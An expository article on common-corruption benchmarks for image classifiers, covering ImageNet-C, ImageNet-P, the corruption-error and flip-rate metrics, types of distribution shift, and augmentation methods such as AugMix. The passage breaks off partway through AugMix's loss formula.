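# Common-corruption benchmarks and out-of-distribution generalisation, from ImageNet-C (2019) to open-world novelty

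## What distribution shift, corruption and novelty mean

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. Common-corruption benchmarks measure how often a classifier still picks the right label after noise, blur, fog, compression or a similar defect has degraded the picture. Researchers also use the scores as evidence of how a model behaves on data unlike its training data. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) set this pattern with ImageNet-C, a test set made by degrading ordinary photographs.

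Engineers train an image classifier on a training set, a collection of pictures that people have labelled, by adjusting the numbers inside a neural network until its outputs mostly match the labels. They then score the network on a test set, a separate collection of labelled pictures that they didn't use in training. The usual score is top-1 error, the share of test pictures for which the network's highest-ranked class is wrong. Much of this research uses ImageNet, an image collection whose standard version has 1,000 classes, such as toucan and pelican, so a network guessing at random would be wrong about 99.9% of the time.

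A distribution is the mix of images and labels that a source yields, including how often each appears and which labels go with which images. Training and test images normally come from the same distribution. The test error is then a fair estimate of the error on further images from that distribution, but the statistics behind the estimate don't cover images from any other. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls it the closed-world assumption when developers suppose that the data a system receives in use will follow the same distribution as the data in the laboratory. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is used on afterwards.

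Ordinary test accuracy can still help predict accuracy on other data. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared 78 standard ImageNet models on the original test set and on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to collect the same kind of test set. Higher accuracy on the original set almost perfectly predicted higher accuracy on the new one. But all 78 models did worse on the new set, and finding out how much worse required collecting and labelling new photographs.

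### Fog, a foreign road and a vehicle without a label

Suppose a classifier of road vehicles has learned from clear-weather photographs of European streets, with the labels car, bus, truck, motorcycle and bicycle. Then it meets fog. The standard optical model, Koschmieder's law, gives the brightness of each pixel in a foggy picture as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−β·d)

where J is the brightness in clear air, A is the brightness of the fog itself, and t is the share of the light that gets through. That share falls exponentially with the distance d to the object, at a rate β that grows with the density of the fog. With β at 0.06 per metre, a truck 10 metres away keeps about 55% of its contrast and a truck 50 metres away keeps 5%, which is the conventional limit of visibility. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use this law to add fog to simulated driving scenes at three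 densities, the thickest of which has that 50-metre limit.

Fog is a covariate shift. In the notation of *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), where X is the picture and Y is its label, fog changes the distribution of inputs P(X) but not P(Y|X), the rule that leads from an input to its label, so a truck in fog is still a truck. This definition fits less well when the fog is thick enough to hide the truck, because the label can no longer be determined from the pixels. A benchmark keeps "truck" as the correct label because its makers know what the clear picture showed, so some of the error at the highest severities may be unavoidable for any classifier.

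Performance can fall steeply for detectors, which have to find the vehicles in a scene as well as name them. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) reports a recall of 0.076 in very heavy simulated fog, meaning that the detector found 7.6% of the objects present. Training a separate model for that density of fog raised recall to 0.232, which still left more than three-quarters of the objects undetected. Information lost to the fog probably explains some of these misses, although a weak detector would produce the same pattern.

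A programmer made this fog, so the shift is synthetic. Taori and colleagues call a shift synthetic when someone creates it by modifying existing pictures, and natural when the test set consists of unmodified ones. Panwar and colleagues point out that real fog arrives together with changes in lighting and traffic, that researchers can record its severity but cannot choose it, and that there is usually no clear picture of the same scene for comparison. Images of real fog are also scarce. Foggy Driving, one of the real collections they list, has 101 images. Simulated fog lets the experimenter vary one thing at a time, but it leaves open whether a model that copes with the simulation would cope with real fog.

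Photographs from another country are a less tidy, natural shift. In *IDD*, Varma, Subramanian and colleagues (2018) tested a model on photographs of Indian roads after it had learned to label every pixel of street scenes from Cityscapes, a European collection. They scored only the 16 labels common to the data sets in their comparison. For each label, they calculated the overlap between the predicted and true regions as a percentage of the total area the two covered, then averaged these percentages across labels. The model scored 76% on Cityscapes and 34% on the Indian photographs. Its score for cars fell from 94% to 58%, and its score for buses from 78% to 19%.

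Part of such a drop could mean that Indian streets are harder to label. Comparing two models on the same Indian test controls for this. The model trained on Indian roads scored 70, and the one trained on European roads scored 34. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from where the model's training pictures were taken, although the Indian data set was also about twice as large. Transfer was better in the other direction, with the Indian-trained model scoring 49 on European pictures.

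Sharma, Mhatre and colleagues (2025), in *The Urban Vision Hackathon Dataset and Models*, found a gap of the same kind with newer detectors. Their best model scored 0.67 on a 0-to-1 detection scale for cars, buses and trucks in Bengaluru, while the same design trained only on COCO, a general-purpose photograph collection, scored 0.40. Their pictures came from traffic cameras mounted high above the road, so both country and viewpoint changed, and we cannot tell how much of the gap each caused.

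Sharma and colleagues left motorcycles and bicycles out of that comparison because the two datasets label them differently. COCO's annotators draw the box around the vehicle alone, while the Bengaluru annotators included the rider. A detector that had learned to draw COCO's boxes would therefore be wrong on the new data, because the correct answer for the same picture had changed. Hodge and colleagues call this concept shift, in which P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same.

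Finally, suppose the classifier is shown an auto-rickshaw, the three-wheeled taxi common on Indian roads. Cityscapes has no label for it, and the classifier can only assign labels from its list, so any answer it gives, such as "car" or "motorcycle", will be wrong. More training on blurred or foggy cars would not add the missing class. This is a semantic shift, a term that covers new classes and, in most usage, changes in the meaning of old ones.

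The line between covariate and semantic shift is less clear than their definitions suggest. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) first define semantic shift as the reverse of covariate shift, with P(Y|X) changing and P(X) constant. A street full of auto-rickshaws fits that definition poorly, because the images have changed too. Their second formulation works better. It separates the attributes that determine an image's category from those that can vary without affecting it, and a shift is semantic or covariate depending on which attributes have changed. Which attributes determine the category depends on the list of labels. For a weather classifier, fog would determine the category and a truck would be background. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) gives the example of ImageNet-21K, a much larger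 relative of the standard ImageNet, which includes the labels "beach" and "snow" that other data sets would treat as background.

### Out of which distribution?

Researchers call shifted data "out-of-distribution", or OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) defines data as OOD only with respect to a named reference distribution, which in practice is that of the model's training data. The same image can therefore be OOD for one model and not for another. The auto-rickshaw is OOD for a model trained on Cityscapes but not for one trained on the Indian photographs. Simulated fog was a shift for the detectors in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) because they were tested on it but not trained on it. Panwar and colleagues trained some of their detectors on several densities of simulated fog, so further fog of the same densities is not a shift for those detectors.

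Even when the training set is named, it can be unclear what counts as in-distribution, because a training set is a finite sample and how far its distribution extends is a matter of judgement. A lightly misted street, for example, may or may not belong with the clear ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) takes the strict position that only the training pictures themselves are unambiguously in-distribution, so anyone who builds an OOD test set has to make subjective choices about what to include. No model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to its training data, as *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) stresses, so any claim of OOD performance assumes something about the kind and size of the shift.

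### Average case and worst case

Fog forms without regard to the classifier that will have to see through it. An attacker, by contrast, can study the classifier and alter a picture to suit. Hendrycks and Dietterich separate these two situations with a pair of formulas. Let f be the classifier, x a picture, y its correct label, and C a set of corruptions, each of which is a function c that turns a clean picture into a degraded one. Corruption robustness is

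E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Corruption robustness is the probability that a classifier still gives the right label after a corruption, averaged over all the corruptions. Ideally, the average weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. The weights can change the score a good deal. For example, a vehicle classifier that is right on 90% of noisy pictures, 80% of blurred ones and 40% of foggy ones would score 70% with equal weights. If only one degraded picture in fifty is foggy and the rest are split evenly between noise and blur, it would score about 84% with weights that match those frequencies.

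Adversarial robustness, in the form they print, is

min over δ, with ‖δ‖ < b, of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Here δ is a change to the pixel values, ‖δ‖ is its size, and b is a small upper limit on that size. The formula gives the accuracy under the most damaging change within the limit. Taken literally, it applies the same δ to every picture, because the minimum is outside the probability. Attackers usually compute a new δ for each picture, and accuracy under that kind of attack is the probability that f(x + δ) = y for every permitted δ. This probability is equal to or lower than the formula's value.

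Corruption benchmarks estimate average accuracy over C, the set of corruptions their designers chose. This average and a guarantee against tiny changes cannot replace each other. Heavy fog alters most of a picture far beyond any small budget, so the guarantee does not cover it. Even with a high average over fog and blur, a tailored change that is invisible to a person may still make the classifier label the truck a bicycle.

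### Answering, noticing and adapting

The designers of a car that relies on the vehicle classifier could want three different things when conditions change. The first is the right label despite the shift, so that a truck in fog is still labelled "truck". This is OOD generalisation, and it makes sense only when the right label is one of the classifier's classes. The second is a warning that the input is unlike the training data. This is OOD detection, and it is the sensible request when an auto-rickshaw appears. The third is for the whole system to keep working in a world whose contents or rules have changed.

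The demand for a correct answer can conflict with the demand for a warning, and ImageNet-C has been used to test both. Hendrycks and Dietterich rate a classifier more highly if it labels degraded pictures as if they were clean. Wang and colleagues also used the set to test whether a detection score can tell degraded pictures from clean ones. On their measure, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect separation, a commonly used score reached about 68 for a standard network. A network that processed clean and foggy trucks identically at every stage would do very well at labelling but no better than chance at detection, so a benchmark for one task does not measure the other. Wang and colleagues therefore propose a combined measure that credits a classifier either for accepting a picture and labelling it correctly or for rejecting a picture it would have mislabelled.

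Anyone building a detector must also decide what it should warn about. Hodge and colleagues distinguish inputs foreign to the model from inputs outside the operational design domain, the range of conditions for which the builders claim the system is safe. A Chinese traffic sign lies outside the domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign that appeared in only a handful of training pictures lies inside the domain, but the model may never have learned it. Fog is a similar case if the builders of the vehicle classifier promised that the system would work in it but collected no foggy pictures.

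Adapting to change is a different problem for agents, which choose actions and face the consequences, than for systems that only classify images. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several things that can differ between an agent's training and its use: the situations in which it starts, what it observes, how the environment responds to its actions, and what earns it reward. Fog changes what a self-driving car observes. Ice changes how the road responds to the brakes, even when every vehicle in view looks as it did in training. Researchers call such a change open-world novelty if the designers did not specify it in advance, whether it is a new kind of object or a new rule. Test-time adaptation, which adjusts a classifier on the foggy pictures it is currently receiving, is narrower because the goal is still to assign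 the original labels. A car on ice has to adjust its braking distance, and accuracy on vehicle labels does not measure whether it has done so.

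## ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, the 2019 benchmarks

To build ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote programs for 15 types of image corruption, each with five levels of severity, and ran them on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, the labelled photographs researchers usually use to compare classifiers. This produced 75 degraded versions of each photograph, or 3.75 million test images. Earlier experimenters had chosen their own distortions, such as impulse noise in one study and Gaussian noise with blur in another. Hendrycks and Dietterich hoped that a fixed collection would keep researchers from changing the criteria for success or reporting only the results that favoured their method.

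### Fifteen corruptions in four groups

| Group | Test corruptions | Extra corruption for validation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelate, JPEG compression | Saturate |

Most of these corruptions have an everyday cause. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a picture taken in low light, and impulse noise resembles the stray coloured pixels caused by bit errors. Zoom blur occurs when a camera moves rapidly towards an object. An elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the picture. Pixelation appears when software enlarges a low-resolution image. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens.

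Real corruptions vary even at the same intensity, so Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation where they could. For example, they generated a different fog pattern for each image using the diamond-square algorithm, which produces random cloud-like patterns. But ImageNet photographs have no depth data, so the fog can't thicken with distance as Koschmieder's law requires, and a truck in the background loses no more contrast, on average, than one in the foreground.

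The four extra corruptions, which include speckle noise and spatter, are for choosing between settings while developing a method. Researchers can then keep the 15 test corruptions for the final measurement.

### Why models should not train on the test corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how well classifiers handle corruptions they haven't seen before. People do this well, and the pair give the example of how easily we recognise things through a new Instagram filter. A classifier trained on the test corruptions can score well without this ability, so its score would overstate its robustness.

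They had experimental grounds for this worry. They cite a 2016 study in which Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich fine-tuned a network on one type of blur and found that this did not enable it to cope with other types. Training on several blurs at once could slightly reduce performance. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2017 that training on specific corruptions did not generalise to others.

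In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), an earlier draft of the paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. In the 2019 version, they only discourage this and ask researchers to disclose it. Both versions allow any other training images, and the later one expressly permits other distortions, such as uniform noise.

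That permission leaves a gap, because uniform noise and Gaussian noise both add a random amount to each pixel and differ only in the distribution that amount is drawn from. Training on a corruption similar to one in the test could improve the score much as training on the test corruption itself would, though it doesn't always. Hendrycks and Dietterich tried uniform noise with stability training, which pushes a network to give a noisy picture the same output as the clean one, and the network did no better on the noise corruptions and worse on the benchmark as a whole. But the rule doesn't specify how similar a training corruption can be to a test corruption. ImageNet-C-bar, a test with corruptions unlike the original ones, addresses that question directly.

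### Corruption error

Some corruptions do far more damage than others. Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by comparing every classifier with AlexNet, an influential neural network from 2012. Let E(s,c) be a classifier's top-1 error on corruption c at severity s, and A(s,c) AlexNet's error on the same pictures. The corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s,c) / Σ A(s,c)

where both sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, mCE, is the average of the 15 values of CE. Researchers usually write both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition and lower is better.

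A classifier can get a low mCE simply by being good at recognising clean pictures. To isolate the damage that the corruption does, Hendrycks and Dietterich also compute a relative corruption error. With E₀ and A₀ for the two clean errors, it is

Relative CE(c) = Σ [ E(s,c) − E₀ ] / Σ [ A(s,c) − A₀ ]

The relative mCE is again the average over the 15 corruptions.

AlexNet and ResNet-50, a more accurate 50-layer network from 2015, have clean errors of 43.5% and 23.9%. Suppose, with invented figures for illustration, that they mislabel 80.0% and 61.4% of the pictures on some corruption, averaged over its severities. ResNet-50's CE is then 61.4 / 80.0, or about 77%. Its error has risen by 37.5 points and AlexNet's by 36.5, so its relative CE is 37.5 / 36.5, or about 103%. ResNet-50 is more accurate than AlexNet with or without the corruption, but its accuracy falls slightly more.

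The actual results look much like this example. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 and a relative mCE of 105.0.

### Had robustness "in itself" improved?

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error rate on clean ImageNet images fell by almost half. The results below show how much of that progress carried over to corrupted images. All the networks were trained only on clean ImageNet images.

| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
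|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalisation | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |

The mCE generally falls along with the clean error, but every later network in the table has a higher relative mCE than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich inferred that better accuracy explained most of the improvement, and that corruption robustness "in itself" had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet. Their caption to the same results suggests that it had declined. The ResNets' relative mCE is only slightly above AlexNet's, as the text implies, but the VGG networks' is far enough above it to fit the caption better.

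Hendrycks and Dietterich publish AlexNet's error on each corruption, so we can convert the scores back to error rates. AlexNet mislabels about 79% of the corrupted pictures and ResNet-50 about 61%. Compared with clean pictures, AlexNet's error rises by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37.

The apparent lack of progress depends on subtracting clean error from corrupted error. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2021) instead defines robustness as accuracy on corrupted pictures divided by accuracy on clean ones. By that measure, AlexNet keeps about 37% of its clean accuracy (21 of 56.5 points) and ResNet-50 about 51% (39 of 76), which is a substantial improvement. Subtraction favours weak classifiers because they have less accuracy to lose. A program that labelled every picture "toucan" would be wrong 99.9% of the time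 on both clean and corrupted pictures, so its relative mCE would be zero. Effective robustness addresses this problem by comparing a model's accuracy on shifted data with what its clean accuracy would predict. Researchers later measured it for 204 ImageNet models on newly collected photographs.

The 5% difference in relative mCE therefore shows only that ResNet-50 loses about as many points of accuracy as AlexNet, or slightly more. Hendrycks and Dietterich also conclude that "superhuman" classifiers are decidedly subhuman. This is plausible given the earlier human comparisons they cite, but they did not measure how well people recognise ImageNet-C images.

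### What lowered the score

Hendrycks and Dietterich found several ways to reduce ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7. The one that needed the least computation was histogram equalisation, which evens out an image's contrast region by region before the network processes it. After five more passes through the training images, processed this way, ResNet-50 had an mCE of 74.5, and its clean error fell slightly, from 23.87% to 23.55%.

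Training on Stylized ImageNet brought a larger gain. Geirhos and colleagues made this dataset by repainting ImageNet photographs in the style of other images, which keeps an object's shape but removes its usual texture. A ResNet-50 trained on both the ordinary and the stylised pictures had an mCE of 69.3. According to the leaderboard that Hendrycks and Dietterich maintained with the data, its clean error was 25.41%, about 1.5 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

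The largest gain came from ResNeXt-101, a bigger relative of ResNet with parallel branches in each layer. It had a clean error of 21.0%, an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1, compared with AlexNet's relative mCE of 100. DenseNet-121, in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier ones, is a more telling case because it had a lower mCE (73.4) and relative mCE (92.8) than ResNet-50 despite being less accurate on clean pictures (25.6% error against 23.9%). The claim that robustness had not improved therefore holds for the line from AlexNet to ResNet, but not for the designs that followed.

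Some plausible ideas failed. When Hendrycks and Dietterich removed noise from the pictures before classification, the mCE rose to 82.1. They attribute this to the filter also smoothing away fine detail in pictures that had no noise, so that results improved on the three noise corruptions but worsened on the rest. A test with noise alone would have missed this, which is a good argument for a varied benchmark.

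They expected even larger networks to do better, but the evidence since then is mixed. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) tested a range of popular networks on several corruption benchmarks in *Larger is not Better*. They found that networks with more than 100 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, gained negligible robustness for the extra computation.

Small gains are also hard to interpret because the baseline score varies. The leaderboard lists an ordinary ResNet-50 at 76.7, but Hendrycks and Dietterich note there that another group's scored 80.6. That 3.9-point difference is larger than the 2.2-point gain from histogram equalisation.

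### ImageNet-P and the flip rate

ImageNet-P is a test of stability. Hendrycks and Dietterich took each validation image and made short sequences from it, of more than 30 frames, in which the picture changes very slightly from frame to frame. In one kind of sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel at a time. There are ten kinds in all: two of noise, two of blur, snow, brightness, and four that move, rotate, tilt or rescale the picture. The quantity they measure is the flip probability,

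FP = P( f(x_j) ≠ f(x_{j−1}) )

the probability that the classifier f gives frame j a different label from the frame before it. Noise doesn't build up over time, so in the noise sequences they compare each frame with the clean first frame. The flip rate is the flip probability divided by AlexNet's on the same kind of sequence, and the mean flip rate, mFR, is the average over the ten.

ResNet-18 changed its label between neighbouring frames of the rescaling sequences 15.6% of the time, or between four and five times over 31 frames, although the object only grew or shrank slightly. AlexNet's flip probability on these sequences was 23.5%, so ResNet-18's flip rate, which is its flip probability as a percentage of AlexNet's, is 66.

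The formula for flip probability doesn't include the correct label, so a classifier that calls a toucan a pelican in every frame has a flip probability of zero, as does a program that answers "toucan" to everything. The flip rate is useful only alongside an error rate, but it does add information that mCE leaves out. Batch normalisation, a step that rescales the values passing between layers, cut VGG-19's mCE from 88.9 to 81.6 but lowered its mFR only from 66.9 to 65.1. It also slightly worsened the network's score on a companion measure of how far the top five labels get reshuffled, from 78.6 to 80.5.

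Adversarial Logit Pairing, a training method intended to protect classifiers from attackers, unexpectedly produced one of the better results. Other researchers had already shown how to get past it. On Tiny ImageNet-P, a version with 200 classes and smaller pictures, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a network trained with the method had 41% fewer flips. The method can evidently steady a classifier against accidental changes even though it fails against a determined attacker.

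In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured stability in models that produce no labels. They studied CLIP and DINOv2, families of general-purpose image models from OpenAI and Meta. These models turn a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs use. The researchers applied nine kinds of distortion to each picture at a range of strengths and calculated the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. They judged the models generally non-robust because the embeddings often spread widely. Average classification accuracy in their data was a roughly linear function of this spread, so stability helps to predict correctness, at least for these models.

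### Weights, yardstick and severities

ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruptions equal weight because nobody knows how often each one occurs in the world, and the frequencies would differ between a car's camera and a hospital scanner.

Equal weights would matter less if the corruptions tested 15 separate abilities. Laugros and colleagues checked whether they do by training otherwise identical networks on one corruption each and measuring how much this helped with the others. Their overlapping score for a pair of corruptions is 0 when training on either one gives no help with the other, and 1 when it helps as much as training on the other corruption itself. The three noises overlapped strongly with each other. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage texture, also overlapped considerably.

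The weight given to overlapping corruptions affects the published gains. Laugros and colleagues put the noises, the blurs and pixelation, which overlap, in one group of eight and the other seven corruptions in a second. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an average CE of 81 on the first group and 73 on the second, while one trained on adversarially chosen noise had 60 and 68. The gain was 21 points on the overlapping corruptions and 5 on the rest, which averages to about 13.5 with equal weights for all 15. At the other extreme, counting the overlapping eight as a single corruption gives a gain of 7 points. Neither weighting is the correct one, but the choice between them can halve the apparent progress.

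Dividing by AlexNet's error weights the corruptions unequally. AlexNet mislabels 56.5% of the brightened pictures and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. When another classifier reduces its error by one percentage point, its CE falls by 1.8 for brightness and by 1.1 for impulse noise, so a one-point improvement on brightness counts over 60% more. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. Any fixed baseline does give a usable scale, but a different one would weight the corruptions differently and could reorder classifiers whose scores are close.

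The relative mCE is more exposed to this problem because its denominator, AlexNet's *increase* in error, can be small. On JPEG compression the increase is only 17.2 points. SqueezeNet, a compact network, has a relative CE of 229 on that corruption, and without it SqueezeNet's relative mCE would be about 110 instead of 117.9. ResNet-50's relative mCE of 105.0 likewise averages values from 62 for brightness to 146 for elastic transformations, which stretch small regions of a picture. Its error increases less than AlexNet's in fog and changing light, but more under elastic transformations.

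Hendrycks and Dietterich give no rule for setting the five severity levels and don't tie them to a physical quantity such as visibility in metres. Level 3 of one corruption may not be as harmful as level 3 of another. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests methods for steering a model's internal representation of an image, reports that Gaussian noise visibly harmed CLIP from severity 3, while the closely related shot noise did so from severity 4.

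*SwordBench* leaves out severity 5, the highest level, because the damage often hides the object. The standard mCE gives severity-5 pictures the same weight as any others. If nobody could recognise a fifth of them, a classifier that was perfect on everything else would still have an mCE of about 5. That made little difference when good networks scored 77, but it matters more as scores fall.

ImageNet-C consists of lightly compressed JPEG files. Hendrycks and Dietterich strongly prefer that researchers use these files rather than regenerate the corruptions, so that everyone tests on identical pictures. Because the files are compressed, no corruption appears alone. A picture with Gaussian noise also has some JPEG damage, and the compression may alter the noise because it discards fine detail. I think having identical test pictures is worth this drawback, provided that nobody compares a score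 on the saved files with a score on newly generated ones.

### "General robustness gains"

These choices affect how well the benchmark measures robustness to its own 15 corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich also claimed that, because the corruptions are diverse and numerous, research that improves the score "should indicate general robustness gains". If they are right, a classifier with a lower mCE should also do better on corruptions outside the set, and perhaps on other kinds of shift.

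Laugros and colleagues found two simple corruptions to which gains on ImageNet-C did not reliably carry over. One paints a border of uniform colour, between 10 and 45 pixels thick, around the picture. The other imitates an obstructed view, which is common, by covering a randomly placed square. Neither overlapped with any of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. They tested four ResNet-50 networks known to do better on ImageNet-C than the ordinary one, and three of them did worse than it on both new corruptions, despite their lower mCE. The network trained on Stylized ImageNet had a CE of 56 on borders against 53 for the ordinary network, and 69 on obstructions against 63. The fourth, which used an augmentation method called AugMix, was slightly better on borders and no different on obstructions.

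A training method proposed in *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) improved results more on synthetic corruptions than on photographs of real bad weather and darkness. The method finds the filters in a network's first layers whose outputs change least under corruption, and builds on those. The paper tests it on six network designs that label every pixel of a street scene. On Cityscapes-C, which adds synthetic corruptions to European street pictures, all six designs improved, by an average of 4.1 points of overlap. On ACDC, which contains real road photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, the average improvement was 0.9 points, and two designs got slightly worse. The design that gained the most on Cityscapes-C, 6.3 points, lost 0.2 points on ACDC.

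The 15 corruptions don't include night driving, which may explain part of the difference. But fog is one of them, and the six designs still improved by only 1.4 points on average on ACDC's foggy pictures, much less than on the synthetic corruptions.

### The same recipe on other data

The ImageNet-C method is easy to apply to other test sets by running the corruption programs on the images and keeping the labels. Hendrycks and Dietterich used it to make CIFAR-10-C from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. CIFAR-10-C is popular because experiments on it are quick, but it may be a poor substitute for ImageNet-C, since Hendrycks and Dietterich warned in their 2018 draft that results on images this small do not predict corruption robustness on larger ones.

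*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* applied the ImageNet-C method to object detectors with COCO-C. The losses are similar in scale to those on ImageNet-C. In tests by Yang and colleagues, Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, scored 37.6 out of 100 on the clean COCO pictures and 17.5 on the corrupted versions, while the newer YOLOv8s fell from 46.1 to 25.5.

ImageNet-3DCC addresses the flat fog of ImageNet-C. According to Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, its corruptions account for the scene's geometry, so a program can blur the background and leave the foreground sharp. The added realism hasn't changed results much so far. Yang and colleagues report scores of 76.7 on ImageNet-C and 73.2 on ImageNet-3DCC for an ordinary ResNet-50, and 53.6 and 53.1 for ConvNeXt, a stronger network from 2022.

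As more papers adopted the method, they used the name "mCE" for different calculations. *CORE-STACK+* (2026), which proposes a way to combine several models, reports an mCE over 19 corruptions, including some that Hendrycks and Dietterich had reserved for validation. An mCE like this is useful for comparing methods within one paper, but it shouldn't be ranked against scores over the original 15 corruptions.

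The best entry on Hendrycks and Dietterich's leaderboard for ResNet-50 networks, last updated in 2022, has an mCE of 53.6. It combines two forms of data augmentation. Its clean error is 24.2%, slightly worse than the ordinary network's, so almost none of the gain comes from better recognition of clean pictures.

Much larger models have since scored far below that. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an image model with seven billion parameters, reports a corruption score of 19.6, the lowest of the nine models it compares and apparently the best published so far. The results table gives no baseline, so the score could be an mCE in the 2019 sense, which would mean the model mislabels about 15% of the corrupted pictures, or a plain average of errors, which would mean about 20%. Either is much lower than ResNet-50's 61%, although DINOv3 also received its pictures at a higher resolution. Models trained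 on web-scale data may also have had blurred and compressed pictures in their training sets, a problem that researchers later designed LAION-C to address.

At this level, clean accuracy no longer explains the corruption score. *DINOv3* compares five models with clean errors between 11.6% and 12.7%, and their corruption scores range from 19.6 to 33.0, where lower is better. The largest of the five, EVA-CLIP, with 18 billion parameters, has the worst score. The ranking on corruptions also differs from the ranking on other difficult pictures. DINOv2 has a corruption score of 24.1, better than the 30.0 of SigLIP 2, a model that learned from images and text together. But on ObjectNet, a set of deliberately hard but uncorrupted photographs, SigLIP 2 labels 78.6% correctly and DINOv2 66.4%.

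## ImageNet-C-bar, a test with corruptions unlike the original ones

Three researchers at Facebook AI Research published ImageNet-C-bar in 2021. It tests whether gains on ImageNet-C carry over to ten new corruptions, which they picked for being unlike the original 15.

*Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) gave grounds for doubt before either benchmark existed. In its experiment, people and three networks sorted the same pictures into 16 categories. A small amount of random noise cut the accuracy of the best network, VGG-16, from 90% to 44%. People's accuracy fell only from 80.5% to 75%, although they saw each picture for just a fifth of a second. The networks had learned from ordinary photographs, so the experiment did not test whether training on noisy pictures would close the gap.

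In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion recognised pictures with that distortion far better than people did, but it usually improved little on other distortions and sometimes got worse. The clearest failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise shifts each pixel's brightness by a random amount. A network trained on either one performed close to chance on the other, where chance was about 6% correct with 16 categories.

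More variety in training didn't solve the problem. Geirhos and colleagues trained each network on eight distortions at once, leaving out one of the two noises. These networks did well on all eight but got only 11% to 14% right on the missing noise, compared with more than 70% for a network trained on that noise. They always added the uniform noise to greyscale images with contrast reduced to 30%, so a network trained without it may have faced an unfamiliar combination as well as an unfamiliar noise.

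### How augmentation alters the training pictures

Data augmentation means training a model on randomly altered copies of its training pictures. The four methods that matter for ImageNet-C-bar alter the pictures in quite different ways.

In *AutoAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018) used a search algorithm to choose the alterations. The algorithm builds a policy from many pairs of simple operations, such as a rotation followed by a shear, and gives each operation a probability and a strength. During training, one pair is picked at random for each picture. The algorithm searches for the policy that gives the highest accuracy on ordinary validation pictures, so any gain on corrupted ones is a by-product.

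Patch Gaussian, from *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019), adds Gaussian noise to a square patch of an image. A large enough patch covers the whole image, while strong enough noise makes the method approach Cutout, an older method that blanks out a square. Patch Gaussian is meant to provide the robustness of training on noise without the usual loss of accuracy on clean images. But Gaussian noise is one of ImageNet-C's 15 test corruptions.

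DeepAugment, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), randomly distorts the weights of a second, image-to-image neural network, then passes each picture through it. The pictures come out distorted in ways that would be hard to write as a formula. The published code draws a new set of distortions about once every 20 pictures. With a ResNet-50, DeepAugment alone has an mCE of 60.4 on ImageNet-C. Combined with AugMix, it has an mCE of 53.6, the best ResNet-50 result on the leaderboard.

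AugMix is the work of Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019). It starts from a dilemma: a single operation gives too little variety, but a long chain of operations soon makes a picture unrecognisable. AugMix therefore runs three short chains in parallel, each with one to three random operations, and averages the results. It then blends that average with the untouched original:

x_mix = m·x + (1 − m)·[ w₁·chain₁(x) + w₂·chain₂(x) + w₃·chain₃(x) ]

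The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. AugMix also changes what the network learns to minimise. For each picture x with label y, training makes two mixed versions and uses the loss

L(p, y) + λ·JS(p; p₁; p₂)

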